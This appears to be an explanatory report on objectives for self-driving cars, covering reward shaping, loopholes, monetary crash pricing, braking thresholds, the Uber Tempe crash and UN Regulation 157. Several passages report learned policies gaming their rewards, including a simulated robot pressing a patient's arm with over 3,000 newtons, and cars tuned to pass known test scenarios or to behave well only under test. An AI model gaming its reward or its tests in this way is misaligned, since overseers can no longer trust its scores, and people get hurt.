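$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_1)$$

All the terms in between cancel, so a car that swerved into the oncoming lane would lose points on the way in and regain them on the way back. If Φ is also the same for every possible ending, the shaping cannot change which policy scores best. Eight of the ten closely studied publications clearly used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

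### Loopholes

A loophole lets a car score well by doing something the designer never wanted, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress or, in Roach's case, waiting at green lights. Knox and colleagues suggest checking for loopholes by taking a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two drives' returns. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

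When the road is blocked, a reward function can favour crashing over waiting, even though waiting is far safer for the passengers. The roundabout reward deducts one point per second, to encourage the car to hurry, and 10 points for a collision. If a broken-down lorry blocks the only way through, the car loses 50 points by waiting for the full 50 seconds. It loses only about 10 by driving into the lorry, because the collision ends the drive and with it the deductions for time. LeTS-Drive's reward avoids this problem in its two-minute drives, because it deducts at most 120 points for waiting and at least 500 for a collision, however gentle.

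Later researchers have repeated the warning. Abouelazm and colleagues trace the problem to how designers formulate the separate aims and add them together, and call for a framework to validate rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety*, from 2025, proposes a hierarchy whose top level covers collisions and other events that end a drive. When one of these events occurs, only its reward counts, so points for speed or comfort at that moment cannot reduce the penalty. But the car presumably keeps the points it has already earned, so the size of the penalty still matters.

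In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) suggests checking the reward mathematically before training. Gu models the reward as a machine with several states. While the car drives normally, it gains points for safety, comfort and progress. If it gets too close to an obstacle, the machine enters a state where the safety score falls and the other two stop rising. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, can then test whether the weighted total of the three scores is ever above zero while the car is in danger. If it never is, comfort and progress cannot make up for unsafe driving.

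The check only covers the properties the designer thinks to ask about. In Gu's example, a collision divides the safety score by a large number, such as 100. A car with 50 safety points would drop to 0.5. But if driving too close had already lowered its score to −50, the collision would raise it to −0.5.

### Outcomes that the reward leaves out

A learning program has no incentive to pursue or avoid an outcome that its reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues listed what a driving reward should cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on people outside. In their judgement, which they acknowledge is subjective, all ten of the rewards they studied closely missed at least one item.

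Eight of the ten rewards end the drive at the first collision, so they leave out what happens afterwards. This matters especially for occupants. If another car clips a robotaxi on a motorway, the taxi might roll on to the hard shoulder or stop across a live lane, where a lorry could hit it. These rewards give both outcomes the same score, so the policy doesn't learn to protect its passengers from the second impact.

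Even a reward for progress can encourage the wrong behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway through its trip with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. If the reward is proportional to distance, both earn the same on average, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels. Such a reward could be dangerous when a car develops a fault. A car with a weak battery would earn half the progress points if it set off and stopped halfway through a tunnel, but none if it stayed at the kerb.

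Counting an outcome twice can also distort decisions. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Suppose the car must either scrape along a barrier or hit a cyclist. Scraping the barrier would damage the car more, so counting that damage twice would push the policy towards hitting the cyclist.

### Tuning by trial and error

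Designers rarely derive the weights in a reward from any principle. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and changed the formula until they liked the result. Knox and colleagues suggest giving every outcome a monetary value, which would replace some of this tuning with published prices.

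Tuning probably removes the obvious loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward. It works less well for rare events. Suppose developers notice their car braking hard for drifting plastic bags. They double the penalty for hard braking and retrain the policy, and the rides become smooth. If no child runs into the road during the test drives, they won't discover that the car now brakes too gently for children. The final policy may also train for much longer than the trial versions did, which gives it more time to learn to exploit flaws in the reward that the developers never saw.

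Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to adjust shaping kept separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward when a car's behaviour shows that they misunderstood what they wanted.

Language models can now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods in which a model writes candidate rewards, a learning program trains policies on them, and the model revises the more successful rewards. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, depending on the reward. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and in later rounds the model mainly adjusted the weights.

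High scores did not always mean good behaviour. One policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than three-quarters of the available reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, and the experiments used simulated robots rather than cars. The paper suggests that people and AI models struggle to judge quantities they can't easily see in a video, such as the force on the patient's arm. Anyone tuning a driving reward by watching simulated crashes would have the same trouble judging the forces on the passengers.

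## What happens when crashes, time and false alarms are priced in money?

Knox and colleagues suggest money as the unit of reward, because anyone can compare a crash penalty in dollars with hospital bills, court awards and what governments spend to prevent deaths. With a penalty of 10 points, nobody can tell whether it is high or low without knowing what else is worth 10 points.

### One unit for everything

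Their proposal, a financial utility function, would score each drive by the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects. They don't write out a formula, but a simple one might be

$$G=B-wt-c-\sum_k n_k h_k$$

Here *B* is what arriving is worth to the passengers, *t* is the time they spend travelling, *w* is the value of that time, and *c* is the cost of energy and wear. In the last term, $n_k$ is the number of people who suffer an injury of grade *k*, and $h_k$ is the cost of each such injury. Every term is in dollars, so the designer can add them without choosing weights. Many of the rewards in the previous sections gave every crash the same penalty. This one sets a higher cost for a broken spine than for a bruise, and the same cost for passengers and pedestrians with injuries of the same grade.

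Researchers already use money as the objective when they train programs for stock trading and tax collection, where profit or cost is the point of the task. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for driving. Many outcomes of a drive have no market price, so a designer would have to estimate what people would pay for them. Knox and colleagues found some of these outcomes easier to price than they had expected, notably the risk of death.

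Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours with the police or time in prison, and these have no obvious common unit. A car that brakes late but safely may frighten its passengers, and surveys don't reliably measure how much they mind. Knox and colleagues wonder whether checking if passengers use the service again would be better.

### The price of a death or an injury

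The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) gives this as the current figure for analyses in 2025 prices in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. USDOT has raised the figure from 9.1 million dollars for 2012 to reflect higher prices and real incomes.

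American agencies price injuries at fractions of this value. The fractions below come from *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates lorries and buses. The table grades injuries by the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and the last column multiplies each fraction by 14.2 million dollars.

| Worst injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value in dollars |
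|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | 43,000 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | 667,000 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | 1.49 million |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | 3.78 million |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | 8.42 million |
| 6, treated as fatal | 1 | 14.2 million |

These amounts cover only the loss of health and life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs for each injured person, then property damage and traffic delays for each crash. The injury grades only rank severity, but the fractions let an objective add injuries together. At these prices, one critical injury counts as much as about 200 minor ones.

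Police at the roadside use cruder categories, which USDOT (2024) also prices. In 2023 dollars, a death costs $13.2 million, an incapacitating injury $1,254,700 and a non-incapacitating injury $246,900. The average injury crash costs $329,500, and the average crash with only property damage costs $9,500. The department issued updated values in December 2025, but the examples below use the 2023 prices unless another year is given.

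In the first section's example of the parked van, the size of the crash penalty determined whether passing at 54 km/h scored better than passing at 36 km/h. When time and crashes are priced in money, the slower pass is clearly better. The faster car saves five seconds, worth about 3 cents to one passenger at USDOT's value of 21.10 dollars per hour. If each collision causes one non-incapacitating injury, the faster car's extra collision risk of 1.9 percentage points costs about 4,700 dollars per pass.

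A monetary reward also does well on the parking test from the previous section. Suppose that a ten-kilometre trip is worth 20 dollars more than it costs to run, that a parked car scores zero, and that every crash is an average injury crash. The indifference point is then

$$q^*=\frac{20}{20+329{,}500}\approx\frac{1}{16{,}500}$$

This is equivalent to one crash every 165,000 km, about one-eightieth of the drunk teenager's crash rate. But a car could crash five times as often as average American drivers have police-reported crashes and still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Many police-reported crashes injure nobody. A regulator who wants robotaxis to match human drivers would need to require that separately.

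### How much risk a saved minute justifies

The same prices imply an exchange rate between time and death. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides for people applying for road and rail grants, values an hour of travel at 21.80 dollars and a life at 13.7 million, both in 2024 prices. The risk of death that one saved minute would justify is

$$\frac{21.80/60}{13{,}700{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{38\text{ million}}$$

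A company that saved one minute on each of 38 million single-passenger trips but caused one extra death would break even in this accounting. Those minutes add up to about 72 years, or roughly one lifetime.

USDOT applies the same method to an imaginary project to replace a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. Each year, ending the delays is worth about 403,000 dollars and preventing the deaths is worth 9.59 million. The project costs 50 million dollars, far more than the time savings alone could justify.

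Time matters even less in an emergency. Ten seconds of delay costs a passenger about 6 cents, so at these prices saving time would almost never outweigh a real danger of injury. Over millions of ordinary trips, though, small time savings could justify a slightly higher speed.

The exchange rate also depends on who bears the risk. If four passengers each save a minute and the added danger falls on one pedestrian, the four minutes justify a risk to the pedestrian of about 1 in 9.4 million. If the danger falls equally on the passengers, each of them should bear no more than 1 in 38 million. The formula therefore permits more risk to a bystander when the car carries more passengers.

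### What the operator pays

The prices so far describe the cost to society, but a robotaxi company pays only part of that. For a company, the expected cost of a crash is closer to

$$H_{private}=\ell D+R+M$$

where *ℓ* is the chance that it has to pay damages, *D* is the amount, *R* is the cost of repairs and of keeping the car off the road, and *M* is the business it loses if customers leave or a regulator suspends its permit. Damages might be higher or lower than the official price of an injury, and a company that would go bankrupt after paying 5 million dollars has little financial reason to distinguish a crash that costs 14 million from one that costs 40 million.

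The official prices also include much more than financial losses. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* puts the cost of a death in 2024 at $2.05 million, counting lost wages and productivity, medical and administrative expenses, vehicle damage and employers' costs. This is 15% of the value of a statistical life for that year. Most of the rest is the value people place on being alive, beyond what they earn and spend.

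Human drivers have a personal reason to care about harm to the people in the car, because they could be hurt too. USDOT cites an estimate that only 10% of the crash costs of cars and other light vehicles are external, meaning that they fall on people other than the vehicle's users. In a robotaxi, the risk of injury that would make a human driver slow down falls on the company's customers, and the company counts their injuries only if a court, an insurer or the market makes it pay.

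The liability rule determines which injuries the operator has to pay for. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser review economic models of these rules in *When Engineering Meets Economics*. Under strict liability, a party pays for all the damage it causes, while under a fault-based rule it pays only if it also failed to take due care. Shavell, a legal scholar, proposed in 2020 that the owner of an automated car should pay the state, instead of the victims, for every accident involving the car. The table applies a plain reading of these rules to crashes that injure a taxi's passengers, and treats the operator as the owner of the car and responsible for its software.

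| Crash | Fault-based liability | Strict liability | Shavell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software brakes late and the taxi hits a barrier | Pays, if braking late was careless | Pays | Pays |
| The taxi drives carefully but skids into a barrier on invisible ice | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| A lorry driver looking at a phone hits the waiting taxi | Doesn't pay | Probably doesn't pay, as the lorry driver caused the harm | Pays |

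Only Shavell's rule gives the operator a financial reason, beyond avoiding repair bills and lost business, to protect its passengers from the lorry. Under the other two rules, an objective built from the operator's costs gives passengers' injuries little weight, much as NAVSIM's score leaves out the same collision. Di and colleagues describe another model, in which the manufacturer pays when everyone else has taken due care. The manufacturer would then pay for the crash on the ice but not for the collision with the lorry.

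A drawback of Shavell's rule is that injured passengers would need insurance or some other source of compensation. Di and colleagues call his proposal somewhat unrealistic and note that compensating victims can conflict with encouraging care. A fault-based rule may encourage companies to take the right precautions but still leave victims with nothing after a crash that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

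Competition could give companies some reason to protect passengers, who can switch to another company. But serious crashes are so rare that passengers can't judge from experience which company protects them better. Contracts matter too, since one firm may run the taxis and another write the software. If the software firm earns a fee per kilometre while the taxi firm pays the damages, the firm that writes the objective doesn't pay for crashes. Di and colleagues suggest designing better contracts with agency theory, the economics of getting one party to act in another's interest.

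### When to brake for something that may not be there

Suppose a taxi's sensors detect something in the lane that could be a pedestrian or a drifting plastic bag. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm that braking would avoid if the hazard is real. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, because the stop is wasted if there was only a bag. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pH$. The taxi should brake when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means when

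$$p>\frac{F}{F+H}$$

If a collision would cost 99 times as much as a needless stop, the taxi should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds 1%.

Suppose a needless stop delays the people in the taxi and in the cars behind by 50 seconds in total, which costs 29 cents, and one in 10,000 such stops causes an average injury crash from behind, which adds an average of 32.95 dollars per stop. The cost to society is then 33.24 dollars per stop. If the driver behind is liable for the crash, the operator's main loss may instead be annoyed customers. If one needless stop in 20 loses it a customer worth 100 dollars, *F* is 5 dollars for the operator.

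The table compares the thresholds for two hazards. The social values of *H* are official prices, and the operator's are made up. In the first case, the operator would be at fault for hitting a pedestrian and expects to pay 5 million dollars. In the second, another driver is about to run a red light and would be liable for the crash, so the operator expects to pay only 10,000 dollars for repairs and lost earnings.

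| Hazard | Costs counted | *F* (dollars) | *H* (dollars) | Brake if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, who would be killed | Society's | 33.24 | 13.2 million | 1 in 397,000 |
| Pedestrian, who would be killed | Operator's | 5 | 5 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Car running a red light, which would incapacitate one passenger | Society's | 33.24 | 1,254,700 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Car running a red light, which would incapacitate one passenger | Operator's | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

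The operator leaves out harm to people inside the taxi, which leads to opposite errors in the two cases. The taxi brakes too readily for the pedestrian because the operator ignores the risk to passengers of being hit from behind. When a car runs the red light, the taxi doesn't brake readily enough, because the injury to its passenger isn't counted.

The thresholds also depend on what is behind the taxi. On an empty road a needless stop costs only the delay, so *F* is 29 cents and the social threshold for the pedestrian falls to about 1 in 45 million. With a lorry close behind, the threshold could be much higher than the one in the table. A car without rear sensors has to use an average for both situations.

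These thresholds are unsuitable for direct use in a car. Software that reassesses the road ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and few neural networks could reliably tell a 1-in-397,000 chance from a 1-in-40,000 chance. To check such estimates, engineers would need millions of recorded cases in which the network had given a similar probability. A car that braked hard whenever its estimate crossed the threshold would probably stop for shadows and steam. It can instead ease off the accelerator, which does little harm if the hazard turns out to be a bag, and it can wait for more sensor data.

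### The cost of a second look

Waiting may improve the estimate of *p*, but it reduces *H*, because braking later prevents less harm. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes this conflict between speed and accuracy in computing terms. A self-driving car is a distributed system, in which several devices each collect and process their own data and then have to combine it. One camera may have detected a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view. Reconciling the two takes time, and a perfectly accurate picture is useless if it arrives too late. Cooper and Levy borrow a comparison with photographers who try to piece together one picture of a sky full of moving birds, and who may count some birds twice if they hurry.

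The cost of waiting can rise suddenly. A car travelling at 54 km/h needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it is 30 metres from a pedestrian, it can spend about a second checking its data and still stop in time. After that, each extra tenth of a second before braking increases the speed at which it would hit the pedestrian.

| Delay after the last moment at which the car could stop in time | Speed on impact |
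|---|---|
| None | 0 km/h |
| 0.1 seconds | 18 km/h |
| 0.2 seconds | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 39 km/h |
| 1 second | 54 km/h |

Engineers therefore have to decide how accurate is accurate enough, and that decision affects who gets hurt. Cooper and Levy argue that the decision is a matter of public policy as well as engineering. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator usually investigates only afterwards. Cooper and Levy want regulators to have tools that show how a company made this trade-off, so that investigators can tell whether a crash resulted from that choice or from something else, such as a software bug or a broken sensor.

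### A second without brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

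According to the board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Instead, it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it didn't identify in time that she was walking into the car's path.

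The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took control. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, was unhurt.

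Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Its software was still under development and sometimes detected dangers that didn't exist, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently. Such manoeuvres can injure the people inside and surprise the drivers behind. But the delay was a crude way to prevent them, because it held the brakes back for a second regardless of how likely the hazard was or how much harm it could do, whereas a braking threshold takes both into account.

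The rule made more sense if the operator was watching the road. If an attentive operator would prevent 99 out of 100 collisions that the software missed, automatic braking would prevent only a hundredth as much harm as it would without one, and the threshold for braking could be about 100 times higher. That higher threshold is no longer justified once the operator looks away. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber had contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks and poorly overseeing its operators.

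Even after the one-second delay, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Like NAVSIM's collision score, this rule treats a crash at 30 km/h as no better than one at 60. One second of braking at 7 m/s², the most the system allowed, takes about 25 km/h off a car's speed. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash.

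### Braking for nothing

Other companies have had the opposite problem, with cars braking hard unexpectedly. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. The riders had minor injuries. In 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to fix the problem with a software update. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 after a similar investigation.

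The people hurt in the two Zoox crashes were outside the car. If a lorry had been following instead of a motorcycle, the main danger would have been to anyone inside the car. An objective with a fixed penalty for hard braking penalises it equally in both cases.

A needless stop doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. When a pedestrian's life is at stake, even the social threshold in the table allows hundreds of thousands of needless stops for each real pedestrian. NHTSA and the company would need to know what the software detected, what probability it assigned to the danger, and whether it checked behind before braking hard. A monetary objective has the advantage of including both crashes from behind, which alone would push engineers towards a higher threshold, and failures to avoid pedestrians, which alone would push them towards a lower one.

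### Arguments about putting a price on harm

The best argument for using money is that every driving objective already trades risk against something else, even if its designer doesn't admit it. In the roundabout reward from the previous section, a fifth of a second of driving was enough to offset a collision, and no one had to defend that trade-off because no one had written it down. If a company published a price of 500,000 dollars for a passenger's death, anyone could compare it with the official figure of 14.2 million dollars and ask for an explanation. Dollar prices also let regulators compare two companies' objectives, which they can't do with points.

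Official prices also have weaknesses. Someone who would pay 142 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying would not accept 7.1 million dollars for a 50% chance of dying, although both amounts imply the same value per life. In an emergency, a passenger may face a risk that large. The usual reply is that engineers choose the policy long before the crash, when each future passenger faces only a tiny risk. That is a good reason to use the prices when training a policy for millions of trips, but it gives little comfort to a passenger whose car's software has just compared their life with repair bills.

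Prices based on what people will pay also tend to favour the rich. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values time as a percentage of hourly income. In its guidance for grant applicants, the department uses national averages, so wealthier travellers' time isn't valued more highly. A robotaxi company might instead use its own customers' incomes. If it valued their time at 200 dollars an hour, each minute saved would justify about nine times as much risk of death as it does under the official figure, including risk to pedestrians who earn far less.

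Official prices also differ. USDOT values the average crash without injuries at 9,500 dollars, while FMCSA values one involving a large lorry at 49,398, partly because it includes traffic delays. A car using the higher figure would take more risk of injury to avoid a crash that only damages property. Prices can also change for political reasons. In 2025 USDOT removed its values for carbon dioxide emissions, in line with an executive order, so a car trained only on the department's prices would not be directly rewarded for reducing those emissions.

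Traffic laws are even harder to price. A car whose objective treats a 200-dollar fine only as a cost will break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than 200 dollars. But legislators usually intend a traffic rule as a prohibition and the fine as a way to enforce it.

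## What happens when the objective is to satisfy the rules?

Developers who don't want a car to break a rule whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty can make obedience the objective, so that the driving policy scores well when it breaks no rules. But automated cars are subject to several kinds of rules, and a car can satisfy one kind without satisfying another.

### Laws, tests and standards

Traffic law applies to every driver and covers matters such as red lights, speed limits and solid lines. An approval test puts one model of car in a situation with stated speeds and distances and requires it to avoid a crash. A general safety standard sets a level of safety, such as that of a competent and careful human driver, for everything the car may meet on the road, and the manufacturer must show that the car reaches it.

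The taxi waiting at a red light while a lorry approaches from behind obeys traffic law by staying where it is, and might break the law by moving. A test of how it responds to hazards ahead wouldn't cover the lorry. Under a general standard, an investigator could ask whether a careful driver would have checked the mirror and pulled out of the way. The taxi might fail that standard even though it broke no traffic law and passed every test.

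A car can also obey specific traffic rules, such as speed limits, and still drive dangerously. In the first section's example, a car that passes a parked van at 54 km/h hits someone in 2% of passes, yet its speed may be within the limit. Many countries have laws against careless driving that would cover this, but a simulator can detect a car running a red light far more easily than careless driving. A developer who turns traffic law into a score will therefore probably rely on the rules that are easy to measure.

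### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains all three kinds of rule. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, avoid unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users, and cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

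The regulation counts a collision as preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, in which case the automated car should avoid it too. It offers two models of this driver as guidance. In the first, the driver responds to a vehicle cutting in from the next lane as follows.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices the movement | When the vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
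| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Reaches full braking | After a further 0.6 seconds, at 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

This driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and never steers to avoid a crash.

The regulation also has a formula that defines the duty directly. Let $v_{rel}$ be the closing speed in metres per second. The automated car must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the time to collision satisfies

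$$TTC>\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

This describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers $0.35\,v_{rel}$ metres of the gap before it brakes and $v_{rel}^2/12$ metres while braking. Dividing the total by $v_{rel}$ gives the formula. The duty applies only if the other vehicle is travelling at a steady speed lower than the car's and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

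### Crashes that a compliant car may still have

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h when a lorry pulls out of a slow queue at 36 km/h. The closing speed is 20 metres per second, so the formula requires the car to avoid the lorry if the time to collision is more than about two seconds, which is a gap of about 40 metres. The first driver model would need a similar gap for a 2.5-metre-wide lorry moving sideways at 0.6 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane.

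The table shows what happens at other distances if the car responds exactly as the formula assumes. The last column gives the car's delta-v if it weighs 1.5 tonnes, the lorry weighs 15 tonnes and the two move together after the collision.

| Gap when the lorry crosses the line | Does the formula require the car to avoid it? | Closing speed on impact | Car's delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Yes | No impact | – |
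| 35 m | No | 29 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 30 m | No | 40 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 20 m | No | 56 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 10 m | No | 69 km/h | 62 km/h |

Even in the last four rows, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. It must brake as hard as the car can if necessary, and reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. *UN Regulation 157* calls for some automated cars to prevent crashes that a human could not, and its general clause requires a car to avoid any collision it safely can. But the cut-in rule sets no maximum delta-v. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the system can only reduce the severity of an unpreventable crash.

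The rules also set no firm numerical requirements for some other crashes. If a vehicle cuts in and then brakes, or comes towards the car in the car's own lane, the system must try to soften the collision. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and walking across at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only needs strategies that make a collision less likely.

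The regulation's guidance covers three critical scenarios: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In all three, the danger is in front. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers a lorry approaching from behind, but a policy trained only on these scenarios would not learn to get out of the lorry's way.

### How careful is the model driver?

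*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both driver models with real people. The study used recordings of 38 near-crashes in which American drivers had braked for a vehicle cutting in, and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

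The first model reacted in 34 of the events and braked later than the person had in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second. It crashed in three, all of which involved vehicles moving sideways relatively fast. Its weakness is that it waits 1.15 seconds before braking, however fast the other vehicle moves sideways. In that time, a vehicle drifting at half a metre per second moves about 0.6 metres and may still be in its own lane, while one crossing at two metres per second moves 2.3 metres.

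The second model predicts the paths of both vehicles and brakes in proportion to the danger. It did not crash in any of the 38 events and braked earlier than the person in 28 of them, but it was sometimes oversensitive. In one event, it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

A regulator who relied on the first model might excuse an automated car for a crash that ordinary drivers avoid. The second model might set too high a standard. If it slows for a harmless wobble and the other vehicle swerves a moment later, it will already be out of danger, so it could be credited with preventing a crash that a careful person could not. A car that copied this behaviour would also brake unnecessarily more often, which would increase the risk of being hit from behind.

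The sample was small, covered only cut-ins, and left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered to avoid the crash. About two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or somewhat less safe than average. If so, a careful driver would have braked earlier than this group did, which makes the first model's delay look even worse.

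### Tuning a car to the test

Developers get no credit for exceeding a pass mark. Suppose two versions of a car's software both respond in 0.35 seconds, but version A brakes at 6 m/s² and version B at 8 m/s². Both avoid a collision in every cut-in that the formula covers, so both pass. If a lorry pulls out 30 metres ahead, A hits it at 40 km/h and B at 20 km/h. A score based on the share of tests passed would rate the two versions equally, and a penalty for hard braking would give A the higher score.

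If A could brake harder than it does, it might breach the emergency braking rule. The cut-in test alone would not reveal this, so an inspector would have to look at crashes the car is allowed to have.

Developers also know the scenarios in advance. Zenzic's *ALKS Technical Report* (2022) describes a trial rating scheme for lane keeping systems in Britain. The scheme tested cut-ins, in which another vehicle enters the lane ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves it. Both manoeuvres were already in Regulation 157 and in the tests of Euro NCAP, an independent vehicle safety programme. Reusing them reduces the burden on manufacturers, but also gives every manufacturer a reason to train on the same few manoeuvres.

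Testers can vary the numbers in a scenario so that a developer can't prepare the car for only one exact distance and speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses how to choose those numbers. Regulation 157 lists the vehicles' speeds, sizes and distances, how fast they move sideways and how hard they brake. Testers may add conditions such as lighting and road grip. But if a camera has trouble with an unusually shaped trailer, testers could vary the speed and distance of an ordinary car thousands of times without discovering the problem.

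The regulation includes some protection against this. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads. Its ban on unreasonably changing strategy outside the specified conditions should also rule out software that behaves well only when it detects a test. That ban is harder to enforce with a neural network, which may have learned to do better in familiar scenarios without anyone programming it to.

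### General standards and where they apply

The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems relies less on set scenarios. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, giving the draft the provisional number 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

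Under this approach, a manufacturer must present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a parallel set of global rules, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for those rules, also requires a safety management system, continued monitoring of vehicles in service, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

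A safety case is harder to game than a list of scenarios because it has no single score to maximise, but it gives the manufacturer more say in what counts as good enough. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and no approach would be presumed better than another. The authority reviewing the safety cases would therefore have to notice if one company chose a model driver that brakes late, like the first one Olleja and colleagues tested, and another chose one that brakes early.

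The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 added provisions for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment also removed limits on the number of vehicles that can be approved, which makes mass production of valet parking systems possible.

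Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words as the UN. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and do not set a level of driving skill for software. NHTSA can seek a recall if it suspects a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require companies to get permits.

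### Ranking the rules

In an emergency, a car may be unable to obey every rule. A rulebook therefore ranks the rules by importance and measures how badly each possible path would break each one. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first, and moves to the next rule only if paths tie.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 54 km/h. The car can brake in its lane at 8 m/s², or swerve 1.5 metres sideways, across a solid line into an empty oncoming lane.

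| Rule, in order of importance | Brake in lane | Cross the solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure anyone | Hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h | No injury |
| Do not cross a solid line | Obeyed | Broken for two seconds |
| Keep making progress | Stops | Continues |

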